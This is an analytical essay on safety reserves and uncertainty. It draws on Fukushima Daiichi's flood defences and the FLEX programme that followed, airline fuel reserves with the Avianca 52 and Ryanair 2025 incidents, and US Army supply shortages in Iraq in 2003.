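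TEPCO estimated that fuel damage in Unit 1 began at about 18:50, little more than three hours after the largest wave. Its analysis appears in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). Fuel damage began in Unit 3 on 13 March and in Unit 2 on 14 March. Hydrogen explosions damaged the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4.

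### Why thirteen generators were not enough

The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators. Spare copies protect well against separate faults, but much less well against a common-cause failure, in which one event disables all of them. Let *p* be the chance that a single generator fails on its own when needed, *n* the number of generators, and *c* the chance that a shared cause disables the whole set. Then

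P(all fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 1 in 100 and *c* is 1 in 1,000. Two generators would both fail about 11 times in 10,000, compared with 1 time in 10,000 without the shared cause. Going from two generators to 13 reduces this only to about 10 in 10,000, because almost all the remaining risk comes from *c*. To reduce *c*, an operator has to make the generators differ in location and in what they depend on.

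TEPCO had done some of this. Ten of the generators depended on the pumps at the shore for cooling water, but one each at Units 2, 4 and 6 was air-cooled. All three appear to have escaped the flood, but it ruined the basement switchgear and panels that connected two of them to the plant. Only the air-cooled one at Unit 6, which stood higher up in a separate building, kept supplying power. Two days later, workers ran electricity from it to Unit 5, and both reactors reached cold shutdown on 20 March.

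The flood also defeated a broader form of protection called defence in depth, in which a plant has several levels of safeguards. If the equipment for normal operation fails, other systems can return the reactor to a safe state, and if those fail too, further systems can manage the accident. This works only if the levels fail separately. At Fukushima Daiichi, the water disabled equipment at all three levels together.

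### What TEPCO had calculated

Japanese regulators did not require operators to reassess flood hazards, but TEPCO did so several times. It usually used a method published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers in 2002, which relied on historical data and assumed that no tsunami-generating earthquake would occur on the stretch of the Japan Trench directly off Fukushima. In 2009 TEPCO used newer data on tides and the sea floor and estimated a maximum tsunami height of 6.1 metres. In response, it raised the motors of some cooling pumps.

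Between 2007 and 2009, TEPCO also made a much more worrying estimate, in a trial calculation using a model from the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. The model allowed for an earthquake on the supposedly quiet stretch. TEPCO calculated that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake there could send water to a height of about 15 metres and flood the main buildings. The flood in 2011 was close to this, although the earthquake was much stronger.

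TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), decided that the result needed further study. TEPCO and other utilities asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the competing models, and the review was still under way when the tsunami came. TEPCO took no interim measures in response to the higher estimate, and NISA did not demand any.

TEPCO was sensible to ask outside experts to check the 15-metre figure, which came from a trial calculation with a disputed model. No operator can rebuild a plant every time a model produces an alarming result. But TEPCO could have taken smaller precautions than a huge seawall while it waited. The IAEA points out that key safety equipment was neither in watertight compartments nor on higher ground. Protecting some batteries and switchgear would presumably have cost far less than a seawall, and would have been worthwhile even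 if TEPCO had given the model only a one in ten chance of being right.

Floods had already affected safety equipment at other nuclear plants. A storm surge flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 flooded seawater pumps at a plant in Madras. *Why Fukushima was preventable* argues that European countries significantly improved their plants' defences after the French flood, and that Fukushima Daiichi would have survived if TEPCO had upgraded it to the best standards of the time.

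### Which kind of unknown was it?

The earthquake itself comes closest to an unknown unknown. Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Fukushima was credible, but they had considered the possibility, and similar earthquakes elsewhere gave them some reason not to rule it out.

The wave was a known unknown for the people who did the trial calculation, because they had a height and a mechanism and lacked only an agreed probability. For TEPCO as an organisation, it was closer to an unknown known. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce the danger.

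The combination of failures that the operators faced is the best candidate for an unlisted problem. They lost both kinds of power at several reactors at once, after the earthquake had damaged roads and other infrastructure in the region. TEPCO's severe-accident guidelines did not cover this combination, and its staff had not practised for it. Extra general-purpose equipment would have been useful even if nobody had imagined the exact sequence.

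The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In his preface, its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, traced the fundamental causes to Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. The IAEA report also describes a widespread belief that a major accident was "simply unthinkable" (NucNet, *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report*). That belief helps explain why nobody forced TEPCO to act sooner. National culture seems a weaker explanation, because another Japanese company had made a better choice on the same coast.

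### Onagawa's higher ground

The Tohoku Electric Power Company had built its Onagawa plant on higher ground, and the main site stayed above the water in 2011. Its operating reactors shut down safely. Tohoku followed a "dry site" policy, which requires a plant's ground level to be above the highest expected flood. Omoto's *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* counts the margin in that policy among the strengths of Japanese practice.

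Fukushima Daiichi could have been higher too. The land was originally about 35 metres above the sea, and the builders dug it down to make room for the reactors. TEPCO's emergency response centre was at the original height, in an earthquake-resistant building with its own power supply and filtered air. Staff took refuge there and managed the flood from it. TEPCO had opened the building only eight months earlier, because an earthquake in 2007 had affected another of its plants.

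High ground protects against a flood from any source, and nobody has to decide to use it. But it doesn't protect against a fire or a failed transformer, and an operator can't raise a plant after building it. We also can't tell from Onagawa's survival how high is high enough, since a larger wave could have flooded it just as suddenly. Omoto suggests that operators ask where the cliff edge lies and what could move the plant further from it. They can do this without first agreeing on how likely the flood is.

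### FLEX and the reserve of a function

After the accident, the European Union ran "stress tests" of nuclear plants. Operators and national regulators examined how each plant would cope with earthquakes and floods beyond its design basis, and with the loss of power and cooling. They looked for the point at which a plant's safeguards would fail, and for improvements that would let the plant withstand more.

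In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered operators on 12 March 2012 to prepare for external events beyond the design basis. The industry responded with a programme called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". It has three phases, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The plant first relies on installed equipment such as batteries. Staff then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site. Finally, equipment arrives from elsewhere to keep the plant cool indefinitely.

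A later NRC rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), made the requirements general. Plants must be able to cool the reactor core and spent fuel and preserve the containment after losing all AC power and their normal means of removing heat, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *NRC to Issue Final Rule for Mitigating Severe Events at U.S. Reactors* (2019). This requirement applies regardless of what caused the loss.

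Engineers cannot list everything that might cut a plant's power, but they can list what the plant must keep doing. The IAEA lists only three fundamental safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat, and confining radioactive material. A seawall protects only against flooding from the sea, while a portable pump can help remove heat after a tsunami, a tornado, or an event no one has thought of.

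The size of the reserve also becomes easier to work out. Engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor will produce after shutdown, and therefore how much water and power it will need, without knowing the probability of the event. They still have to assume how much of the plant will be usable, and this assumption can be wrong in the same way as the choice of a design-basis flood.

Early cost estimates were low. In 2012, before the NRC issued its order, Power Magazine reported a suggestion that operators might pay up to $2 million per reactor for pumps, generators, cables, satellite communications and other supplies. The industry had not yet written its guidance, so that figure is a poor guide to the final cost. The NRC later analysed the order's costs separately by reactor type and for sites with one, two or three reactors.

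### Whether operators could use the equipment

Portable equipment is little use if people can't connect it in time. Suppose a plant's batteries last eight hours and a crew needs six to fetch and start a generator, leaving two hours to spare. If debris doubles the crew's time to 12 hours, the generator starts four hours after the batteries run out. In Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, the batteries failed within about 15 minutes, so a crew would have had almost no time.

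TEPCO's workers had to improvise something like FLEX, and their experience gives good reasons to doubt that approach. The tsunami left debris across the site and carried off manhole covers, leaving open holes in the ground. A backup power line could not feed Unit 1 because the sockets did not match. Workers started pumping fresh water into Unit 1 at 5:46 the next morning, about 11 hours after fuel damage began.

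Damage at one reactor also hampered work at another. When the Unit 3 building exploded on 14 March, it damaged the hoses and fire engines that were about to resume cooling Unit 1, which went 18 hours without water. At Unit 2, the pressure inside the reactor was too high for the fire engines' pumps. Workers had to open relief valves before water could enter, which was difficult without normal power. On 15 March about 650 people left for another plant because they mistook an instruction to move to a safe place for an order to evacuate the site. An estimated 50 to 70 stayed.

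More pumps would have solved only part of this. The IAEA concluded that alternative cooling can work even after all the main safety systems fail, if operators have reliable instruments and a simple way to relieve the reactor's pressure. Matching connectors and practice under realistic conditions are therefore as much a part of the reserve as the pumps. An early NRC draft of the FLEX rule described an "integrated response capability" that would join the new strategies to plants' existing emergency procedures.

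Choosing where to keep the equipment is also difficult. Nuclear Engineering International reported that planners worried about putting a shared depot where transport was best, because the same place might be exposed to tornadoes or earthquakes. If one event can disable both the plant and the depot, the depot has the same weakness as the generators in the basement.

Operators may also start to count on the reserve for other purposes. *Maximizing the Benefit of Portable Equipment*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, encouraged plants to use FLEX equipment in "risk-informed" regulatory programmes, in which calculated risk helps determine what regulators require. This has an advantage, since staff are more likely to maintain and understand equipment that they use. But if a regulator relaxes another safeguard because portable pumps are available, the pumps are no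 longer entirely spare, just as an aircraft's safety factor is no longer entirely spare if it has to cover a badly drilled hole.

### The American rules in 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now rewriting much of its rulebook. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the agency to revise its regulations and to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". That December the NRC proposed expiry dates for several rules it considered obsolete, including one on aircraft impacts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*.

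The NRC followed with a much larger proposal on 1 July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would formally define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event". Its draft guidance uses "data-backed thresholds" to sort events into categories. The agency expects the package to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the aim was to remove "unnecessary conservatism" and that the commission hoped to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

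Without clear thresholds, a regulator can always ask for protection against one more unlikely event, and money spent on that is not available for likelier ones. Draft NRC guidance would also require equipment to withstand rarer events if its failure would do more harm, which is a reasonable way to distribute margin. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the agency proposed a similarly graded approach to earthquake design, along with changes to how it imposes new requirements on existing plants.

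Rare floods leave little data. Fukushima Daiichi's designers also had data behind their 3.1 metres. Analysts using a threshold will repeat the designers' mistake if they treat a short record with no large floods as evidence that such floods are rare. They will do better if they include geological evidence and earthquakes from similar regions, and add an allowance for what the record may have missed.

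Neither proposal's summary of its main changes mentions the FLEX rule. That rule would matter more if the new thresholds removed some floods or earthquakes from the design basis, because a plant hit by one would depend more on its portable equipment and on the people who connect it.

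## Airline fuel reserves

Airline crews burn some of their reserve fuel on many ordinary flights, when the wind is stronger than forecast or the airport is busy. Airlines therefore have far more data on how much reserve they need than nuclear operators, who may never need their portable pumps. Regulators let some airlines carry less reserve fuel when the data support it. Crews also follow an unusually clear rule for using their reserves. Even so, in October 2025 a Boeing 737 landed at Manchester with only a third of the fuel it should have had left.

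### The layers of a flight's fuel

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, has airlines work out a flight's fuel in layers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses much the same ones. Take an invented flight that should burn 6,000 kg on the way to its destination, and 2,200 kg an hour if it has to circle before landing:

| Layer | Fuel (kg) | What it is for |
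|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 200 | Moving and queuing on the ground before take-off |
| Trip | 6,000 | The planned route, with the forecast wind |
| Contingency | 300 | Differences from the forecast, such as stronger winds or a longer route |
| Alternate | 1,200 | Flying to a second airport after failing to land at the first |
| Final reserve | 1,100 | 30 minutes of circling, for whatever the other layers did not cover |
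| Extra | 400 | Anything that worries the captain about this particular flight |
| Total | 9,200 | |

The standard contingency is 5% of the trip fuel, or enough for five minutes of circling if that is more. The Herald lists one further layer, "additional fuel", which airlines load if the other layers would not get the aircraft to an airport after, for example, an engine failure over an ocean. This flight does not need any.

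Contingency fuel is for known unknowns. Planners know that winds vary and that controllers reroute aircraft, but they don't know by how much on a given day. Alternate fuel is for one listed event, a diversion to a second airport, and planners can calculate the amount fairly easily because they have already chosen that airport. The final reserve isn't assigned to any particular event, so it is the closest thing on board to a reserve for unknown unknowns. ICAO sets it by how long the aircraft can stay in the air, much as American nuclear operators chose their pumps by what a plant must keep doing.

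Suppose the headwind is stronger than forecast and the flight burns 4% more than planned, or 240 kg. The contingency fuel covers this, with 60 kg left over. As the flight arrives, another aircraft bursts a tyre and blocks the only runway. The crew circles for 12 minutes, burning 440 kg, in the hope that the runway will reopen. This uses the last 60 kg of contingency fuel and 380 kg of the captain's extra 400 kg. The crew then diverts, burns the 1,200 kg of alternate fuel, and lands with 1,120 kg, just above the final reserve. Without the captain's extra fuel, they could have circled for less than two minutes before diverting.

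The fuel for all these layers is in the same tanks. If the crew had good reason to think the runway would reopen soon, they could have circled on the alternate fuel for about another 33 minutes. But they would have given up the option of diverting to the second airport, and if the runway had stayed closed, they would have had only the final reserve left.

### "Minimum fuel" and "Mayday fuel"

The layers of fuel are separated only in the flight plan, so airlines need a rule to keep crews from casually using the final reserve. Under ICAO's standards, the captain must keep checking that the aircraft will land with that reserve intact and tell controllers when this is in doubt.

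A crew that has committed to land at a particular airport declares "minimum fuel" if any further delay could make it land with less than the final reserve. This warns controllers but does not give the aircraft priority. The crew declares an emergency by calling "Mayday, Mayday, Mayday, fuel" if it calculates that it will have less than the final reserve on landing at the nearest safe airport. Controllers then give the aircraft priority over other traffic.

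In the example, the crew expects to land at the second airport with 1,120 kg of fuel. A delay of just over half a minute would take them below 1,100 kg, so they should declare minimum fuel. If a controller then tells them to expect a ten-minute wait, their predicted fuel at landing falls to about 750 kg and they should declare an emergency.

The final reserve would provide much less protection if airlines could plan to use it. If they let crews count on 15 of the 30 minutes for ordinary queues, many aircraft would reach the airport on a busy evening with only 15 minutes of fuel left, and one blocked runway would create an emergency for all of them at once. Crews may burn the final reserve when they have no better choice, but they have to say so over the radio, and investigators may later ask why.

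### Avianca Flight 52

The crash of Avianca Flight 52 near New York showed how much depends on what crews say. On 25 January 1990, the Boeing 707 from Colombia ran out of fuel while trying to land at Kennedy airport in bad weather. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1991 report, controllers had made it circle in three places: for 19 minutes near Norfolk, Virginia, 29 minutes near Atlantic City, and 29 minutes closer to New York.

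Near the end of the third wait, at about 8:45 p.m., the first officer told a controller, "I think we need priority." When the controller asked how much longer the aircraft could wait, the first officer said about five minutes, and that it could no longer reach Boston, its alternate airport. The controller released the flight towards Kennedy but told the next controllers only that it could not wait more than five minutes, and they handled it like any other arrival.

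The crew abandoned their first approach at about 9:23 because they could not see the runway in time. The captain told the first officer to declare an emergency. The first officer instead acknowledged a change of heading and added that they were running out of fuel. A controller proposed taking the aircraft about 15 miles to the north-east before turning it back, and asked whether that was acceptable given its fuel. "I guess so," the first officer replied. The engines stopped, and the aircraft crashed on Long Island at about 9:34. Seventy-three of the 158 people on board died.

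The Safety Board attributed the crash to the crew, who had managed their fuel poorly and failed to tell controllers that they had an emergency. It also criticised how the American authorities had managed traffic that evening, and the lack of standard terms for low fuel that pilots and controllers would both understand.

By the time the first officer asked for priority, the crew had used their alternate fuel while waiting, so Kennedy was their only option. Today they would have had to declare at least minimum fuel. American controllers already had a definition of "minimum fuel" in 1990, but the first officer instead asked for "priority", which had no agreed meaning. ICAO's two standard calls, adopted in 2012, let a controller recognise a fuel emergency without judging how worried a pilot sounds.

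### The landing at Manchester in October 2025

The crew of Ryanair Flight 3418 used the correct wording but still landed with very little fuel. Malta Air, a Ryanair subsidiary, flew the Boeing 737 from Pisa towards Prestwick, near Glasgow, on 3 October 2025 with 177 people on board. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) published its final report on 24 September 2026, according to Ottopagine's *Ryanair da Pisa atterrò con 363 chili di carburante*.

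Forecasters had predicted Storm Amy, and the crew loaded about two tonnes of extra fuel, as LBC's *Ryanair plane narrowly escaped disaster after landing with just three minutes left* reports. They also chose Manchester as their preferred alternate airport because its weather looked better than Glasgow's.

Haynes (2026), in *Ryanair 737 lands with just minutes of fuel after three go-arounds*, describes the AAIB's findings in detail. On the first approach to Prestwick, at about 264 feet, the aircraft's systems warned of windshear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce lift, and the captain climbed away. The crew circled until another 737 landed, then tried again and got a second warning at about 50 feet.

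The crew had already told controllers that they would go straight to Manchester if this approach failed, but Manchester, which had accepted 19 diverted flights that day, refused to take them. Under its own procedures it should have accepted this flight too, because the decision belonged to the airport's Airfield Control and depended on whether there was room on the ground. Airfield Control instead told air traffic control that the handling agent, which services aircraft at the airport, could not accept the flight. The AAIB could not establish how this had happened.

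While they waited for another airport, the pilots discussed declaring a Mayday so that they could go to Manchester anyway. They agreed that their fuel was not yet low enough, according to the Greek article *Πανικός σε πτήση*. Edinburgh took five minutes to accept them. Dagens PS's *Ryanair-plan landade med nästan tomma tankar efter kommunikationsmiss* reports that Edinburgh's forecast included no windshear warning, although it mentioned that other aircraft had abandoned landings there. The crew met windshear for a third time at 745 feet and climbed away with 2,164 kg of fuel.

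The crew estimated that they would reach Manchester with 500 to 700 kg of fuel, but the flight computer predicted 300 kg. The captain declared a fuel emergency, and this time Manchester accepted the flight. The aircraft landed with 363 kg, compared with a final reserve of 1,101 kg, and the AAIB thought it was unlikely that enough fuel remained for another go-around.

News reports have given different figures for how long that fuel would have lasted. AVweb (2025) reported about six minutes soon after the flight, and LBC's headline gave three. At the rate used to calculate the final reserve, about 37 kg a minute, 363 kg would have lasted ten minutes. During the windshear escapes, however, the engines had burned about 120 kg a minute, and at that rate the fuel would have lasted three minutes. A crew that had to keep abandoning landings would, at that higher rate, use up a full "30-minute" final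 reserve in about nine minutes.

### Whether the crew could have kept the final reserve

After the third windshear warning, the captain could have tried Edinburgh again. The aircraft still had 1,063 kg more than its final reserve, so a successful landing would probably have kept the reserve intact. But another failed approach might have left too little fuel to try again or go elsewhere. The captain avoided that risk by choosing an option that was certain to use most of the final reserve, which seems a defensible use of it.

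A closer airport might have been better still. The crew did not consider Newcastle on the way south, and the AAIB linked this to their high workload and stress, according to Centrum.cz's *Letadlu Ryanairu po třech nezdařených přistáních téměř došlo palivo*. Their preference for Manchester since before take-off may also have influenced them.

The more important decision probably came earlier, when Manchester first refused. If the crew had declared an emergency then, they would presumably have landed at Manchester with much more fuel. They didn't declare one because the threshold depends on predicted fuel, and they still had enough to land somewhere with the final reserve intact. Their main problem was that they were running out of suitable airports, which neither of the standard calls covers. ICAO could let crews declare an emergency sooner, but on a stormy day a dozen aircraft might then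 do so at once, and controllers can't give them all priority.

The extra two tonnes were enough for about 55 minutes of circling. Without them, the aircraft would have run out of fuel well before Manchester on the same route, though a crew with less fuel might not have flown that route. The crew used some of the extra fuel while waiting at Prestwick for a second landing attempt, and without it they might have left for Manchester after the first. Extra fuel gives a crew more options, but they can easily use it up repeating an option that has just failed.

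### When one storm affects every airport

Alternate fuel is enough only if the alternate airport will accept the aircraft and the weather there allows a landing. Planners choose the alternate partly by its weather forecast, but a large storm can close the destination, bring windshear to nearby airports, and fill the rest with diverted flights. This is a common-cause failure, as when one flood disabled Fukushima Daiichi's generators.

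A similar incident had happened two years earlier, in December 2023. A TUI Boeing 787 that had crossed the Atlantic was waiting to land at Manchester, in high winds that disrupted airports across northern Britain. According to the AAIB, the captain decided to divert to East Midlands, the planned alternate, but that airport had no capacity, so the aircraft went to Birmingham. It met windshear there, abandoned the first approach, and landed on the second with less fuel than its final reserve.

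AeroInside's *TUI B788 at Birmingham on Dec 21st 2023, landed below minimum fuel* reports that this crew had diverted early to protect their remaining fuel, and that they declared minimum fuel and then an emergency in the proper order. But after Birmingham's first controller passed them to a second, they stopped adding "Mayday" to their callsign. Standard words help only if each new controller hears them, and information had also been lost at a handover in the case of Avianca 52.

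The AAIB (2016) also investigated a regional jet that could not land at Dublin in high winds in November 2015. Its crew diverted to Belfast, where bad weather delayed their approach, and landed with less than the final reserve. Nobody was hurt on any of these three flights, so the final reserve served its purpose. But in all three, the weather that prevented a landing at the destination also affected the alternate. A planner who treats the weather at the two airports as independent will underestimate how often a crew needs more than the alternate fuel.

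### Carrying less fuel on statistical evidence

Most flights land with nearly all their reserve unused, and carrying it burns fuel. A common rule of thumb is that an airliner burns extra fuel equal to about 3% of any added weight for each hour of flight. In *Landing on empty*, Ryerson, Hansen and colleagues (2015) estimated that an average flight at one large American airline used 4.48% of its fuel to carry fuel still in the tanks on arrival. Much of that was unavoidable because the fuel left on arrival included the required reserves. Carrying contingency fuel beyond what they considered a reasonable buffer accounted for about 1% of the fuel burned.

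Since October 2022, EASA has offered airlines three kinds of fuel scheme. The basic scheme uses standard amounts, such as the 5% contingency. An airline can also get approval for particular variations on the basic scheme, or design an individual scheme. For an individual scheme, the airline must show from its safety data and a risk assessment that its flights will be at least as safe as before, and then keep monitoring the results.

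Under one of the variations, statistical contingency fuel, the airline records how much more or less fuel each flight on a route burned than planned, and carries enough extra to cover a chosen share of the differences. EASA's guidance gives 99% as a typical share, but allows 90% for some longer flights with a suitable airport on the way and two separate runways at the destination.

Suppose the differences on the 6,000 kg route follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 80 kg. Covering 99% of them requires 2.33 × 80, or about 186 kg, which is 114 kg less than the standard contingency. The lighter load saves about 8.6 kg of fuel on a flight of two and a half hours. An airline with half a million such flights a year would save about 4,300 tonnes.

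The method can also add fuel. If the standard deviation on another route of the same length is 160 kg, the airline needs about 373 kg to cover 99% of cases, so the standard 300 kg would be too little. Engineers make the same argument for probabilistic design, which puts more metal where loads are less certain. For ordinary variation in wind and routing, I see no good argument for preferring a flat 5% to a well-kept record.

 

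The records are much less informative about rare days. A daily flight produces about 730 records in two years, and only about seven of them lie beyond the 99% level. A kind of disruption that occurs once in five years on average has about a two in three chance of being absent from those records. Bad days also affect many flights at once, so 730 flights provide less evidence than 730 independent trials would. Comparing planned and actual trip fuel may also reveal nothing about a refused diversion, because a flight that diverts never completes the planned trip.

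Supporters of statistical schemes can reasonably reply that contingency fuel was never meant for such days. The 114 kg saved in the example would have lasted the Ryanair crew less than a minute at full go-around power. The two tonnes they added after reading the forecast did help them. An airline can therefore trim its contingency fuel fairly safely if captains remain free to load extra when a day looks unusual. Trimming becomes more dangerous if managers use the same statistics to discourage captains from loading extra, or if a disruption, such as a blocked runway, comes without a forecast.

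ICAO lets national regulators approve variations in taxi, trip, contingency, alternate and additional fuel, but not in the final reserve. This seems wise, because an airline may go for years without a crew needing the final reserve, and it would learn almost nothing in that time about whether a 20-minute reserve would have been enough.

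## Military supply: the United States Army in Iraq, 2003

Unlike an airliner, which takes off with its whole reserve on board, an advancing army can carry only a few days' worth of supplies. Trucks have to bring most of its reserve forward from the rear in time. In March and April 2003, US troops drove from Kuwait to Baghdad in three weeks with small stocks and a plan for frequent deliveries. They won, but some units nearly ran out of food. By June, supply shortages had put 60% of one division's tanks out of action.

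### Safety stock

Logisticians often measure stock in days of supply, which is the amount on hand divided by the amount used per day. A depot that holds 300 tonnes and issues 100 tonnes a day has three days of supply. Most of a depot's stock covers expected use before the next delivery. The rest is safety stock, kept in case troops use more than expected or the delivery is late.

Suppose troops draw an average of 100 tonnes a day from a depot, with a standard deviation of 20, and a new order takes nine days to arrive. The depot expects to issue 900 tonnes while it waits. If each day's demand is independent of the others, the standard deviation over nine days is 20 × √9, or 60 tonnes. The safety stock is then

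*z* × *σ*ᴅ × √*L* = 1.65 × 20 × √9 = 99 tonnes

Here *σ*ᴅ is the standard deviation of daily demand, *L* is the lead time in days, and a higher *z* gives a larger safety margin. With normally distributed demand, a *z* of 1.65 covers about 95% of cases. The depot should therefore reorder when it has 999 tonnes left.

Deliveries in a war are rarely so punctual. If the lead time also varies, with a standard deviation *σ*ʟ of three days, and *D* is average daily demand, the formula becomes

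*z* × √(*L* × *σ*ᴅ² + *D*² × *σ*ʟ²) = 1.65 × √(9 × 20² + 100² × 3²) ≈ 505 tonnes

The depot now needs about five times as much safety stock, and nearly all of the increase comes from uncertainty about when the trucks will arrive.

Faster delivery does little to reduce the safety stock. If the average lead time falls from nine days to four but still varies by three days, the safety stock only falls to about 499 tonnes, although the depot also needs 500 tonnes less ordinary stock because it has a shorter wait to cover. If the lead time stays at nine days but varies by only one, the safety stock falls to about 192 tonnes. An army that wants to replace stock with deliveries therefore needs them to be reliable as well as fast.

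The formula also assumes that planners know the average demand and that one heavy day does not make another more likely, but in combat heavy days tend to come together. With punctual deliveries, the depot would need 297 tonnes of safety stock instead of 99 if demand on all nine days rose and fell together. A wrong average is worse, because a depot that reorders at 1,405 tonnes will be empty in less than three days if troops use five times the forecast. In 2003, demand for one of the Army's tank parts reached five times the forecast.

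### From the "iron mountain" to fast delivery

Before the Gulf War of 1991, the US military spent months building up supplies in Saudi Arabia. The ground offensive lasted only about 100 hours. *Operational Logistics and the Gulf War* (1992), from the Association of the United States Army, praises the logisticians for sustaining a victorious campaign and counts sending people and materiel home among their main achievements.

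Army planners came to call such a stockpile an "iron mountain" and decided against building another. The *Annual Report 2004* (2004) of RAND Arroyo Center, the Army's research centre at the RAND Corporation, describes the old approach as inefficient, expensive and ineffective for an army that has to deploy quickly. Its replacement, "distribution-based logistics", relies on smaller stocks and frequent deliveries. Units keep enough to cover consumption between deliveries, plus a buffer for ordinary variation and some disruption. RAND adds that the aim is better support, with smaller inventories a usual side effect.

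This approach needs trucks, people to sort cargo, and working communications from the first day. The Department of Defense normally plans for these with a schedule that coordinates the arrival of combat units and the transport companies that support them. Around November 2002, under Donald Rumsfeld, the department set that schedule aside and split the deployment into more than 50 separate orders.

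Combat forces had priority under the new process. *Defense Logistics* (2005), a review by GAO, the congressional auditor, reports that commanders of logistics units had to justify bringing in their people and equipment, often with little success. When combat began, the command responsible for logistics in Kuwait had 515 of the 930 trucks it needed. The main distribution centre there opened with a backlog of about 5,000 pallets. It had about 200 staff shortly before the invasion and did not reach its authorised 965 until May.

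The department had therefore both reduced its stocks and delayed the units that were supposed to make smaller stocks safe. Either choice might have been reasonable alone, because a force that is short of either trucks or supplies at hand can compensate with plenty of the other.

### What ran short

GAO studied nine items and found that troops had experienced shortages of seven between October 2002 and September 2004. It had chosen the nine because of reports that they were scarce, so the proportion is weak evidence about Army supplies in general. The auditors could not find the reported shortages of the other two, chemical-protection suits and helicopter rotor blades.

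| Item | Size of the shortage | Causes identified by GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Track shoes (sections of a tank's track) | For Abrams tanks, demand of 23,462 in April 2003 against a forecast of 11,125 | Forecasts, war reserves, late funding |
| Lithium batteries | Demand of 330,600 in April 2003 against production of 114,772 | Forecasts, war reserves, late funding, slow production |
| Truck tyres | 505 tyres for five-ton trucks in stock in August 2003 against monthly demand of 4,828 | Forecasts, war reserves, late funding, distribution |
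| Packaged meals | Stocks of 500,000 cases against peak monthly demand of over 1.8 million | Forecasts, distribution |
| Body armour | Back orders of 598,000 plates in November 2003 | Slow production, distribution |
| Generators for Marine landing vehicles | 140 shipped, but Marines could confirm receiving only 15 | Distribution |
| Armoured Humvees | 5,330 of the required 8,105 in the region in September 2004 | Slow production |

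Fuel was not among the problems. RAND describes its supply as robust, whereas other supplies were adequate but "operated on the edge".

The effects varied between units. Soldiers in the 3rd Infantry Division reported abandoning equipment for lack of tyres, but the 4th Infantry Division reported that its tyre shortages had not affected its mission. Official readiness reports were little help in measuring these effects. In July 2003, battalions of the 4th Infantry Division reported that about 84% of their Bradley fighting vehicles could perform their missions, but the division's later review put the figure for that period at 32%.

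### Forecasts and war reserves

The military keeps war reserves to supply troops until manufacturers can increase production. Units may not use them to fill peacetime shortages. The Army had not updated its requirements for spare parts in these reserves since 1999. For one common type of lithium battery, it expected to need 180,000 in the first 45 days of a war. Demand in the first two months was nearly 620,000. Officials blamed outdated usage rates and a model that left out some of the radios and other equipment that used the battery.

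The Army's usual forecasting model averaged demand over the previous 24 months and had no wartime setting, so item managers had to make their own estimates, often without knowing how many troops would deploy or for how long. War planners did consult the managers responsible for batteries in the summer of 2002. The Army then found two more manufacturers, but new batteries took six months to produce and demand still exceeded supply.

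These were mostly known unknowns. Army planners knew that tanks wear out their tracks and that radios need batteries, and a better model could have narrowed the range of expected demand. Demand for body armour and armoured Humvees was harder to predict because it depended on later decisions and attacks. Commanders asked for 1,407 armoured Humvees in August 2003 and needed 8,105 a year later.

RAND found that the Army had also funded only about 6% of the war-reserve spare parts that its own model called for in Qatar and the United States. Most of the parts it bought for Qatar, by value, were still in the United States when the war began. Two supply ships were better stocked but had less than a quarter of the required parts.

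More money would not have solved the whole problem, because the Army's full list of requirements left out many of the parts that its vehicles needed. The ships carried about 16,000 kinds of spare part, but troops asked for only slightly more than half of these in 2003, and only about one request in five was for a part on the ships. The full list included only a little more than half of the parts whose failure had previously put Army equipment out of action. RAND thought that more than 90% should have been possible.

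With so little money, managers had to choose which reserves to hold. The manager responsible for tanks and trucks tended to buy expensive items that take a long time to make, such as tank engines, and left out cheap ones such as tyres. This was sensible, since a factory can replace tyres sooner. But in March 2003 the reserve contained 16 tyres for five-ton trucks, and in April units around the world asked for 4,800.

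A cheap item with a short lead time is safe to leave out of a reserve only if managers can order it as soon as they see demand rising, and the Army was slow to give them permission. In October 2002, its supply command identified a need for $4.8 billion but had authority to commit only $2.9 billion. It received authority for the first additional $600 million in January 2003. Several offices in Army headquarters had to review each request, and the command did not receive authority for all of its validated needs until four months after major combat ended. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for all the services, took its requests directly to the Defense Department's comptroller and received more authority within days. The comptroller accepted the agency's requirements without another check because they had already been continuously reviewed.

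### Transport and communications

During the advance, delivery was often a bigger problem than stock. There were enough track shoes at the start of combat, for example. At one point, 1.4 million packaged meals were sitting at a port in the region while some Army units had less than two days' worth left and some Marine support units had less than one day's worth.

The plan was to supply troops with bottled water for only the first five days, but they still needed it after 45 days of fighting, when it took up over 60% of the available trucks. Roads were also worse than intelligence had suggested, and a severe sandstorm briefly stopped deliveries a few days into the war. Because food, water, ammunition and fuel had priority, combat forces waited nearly two weeks for their first shipment of spare parts.

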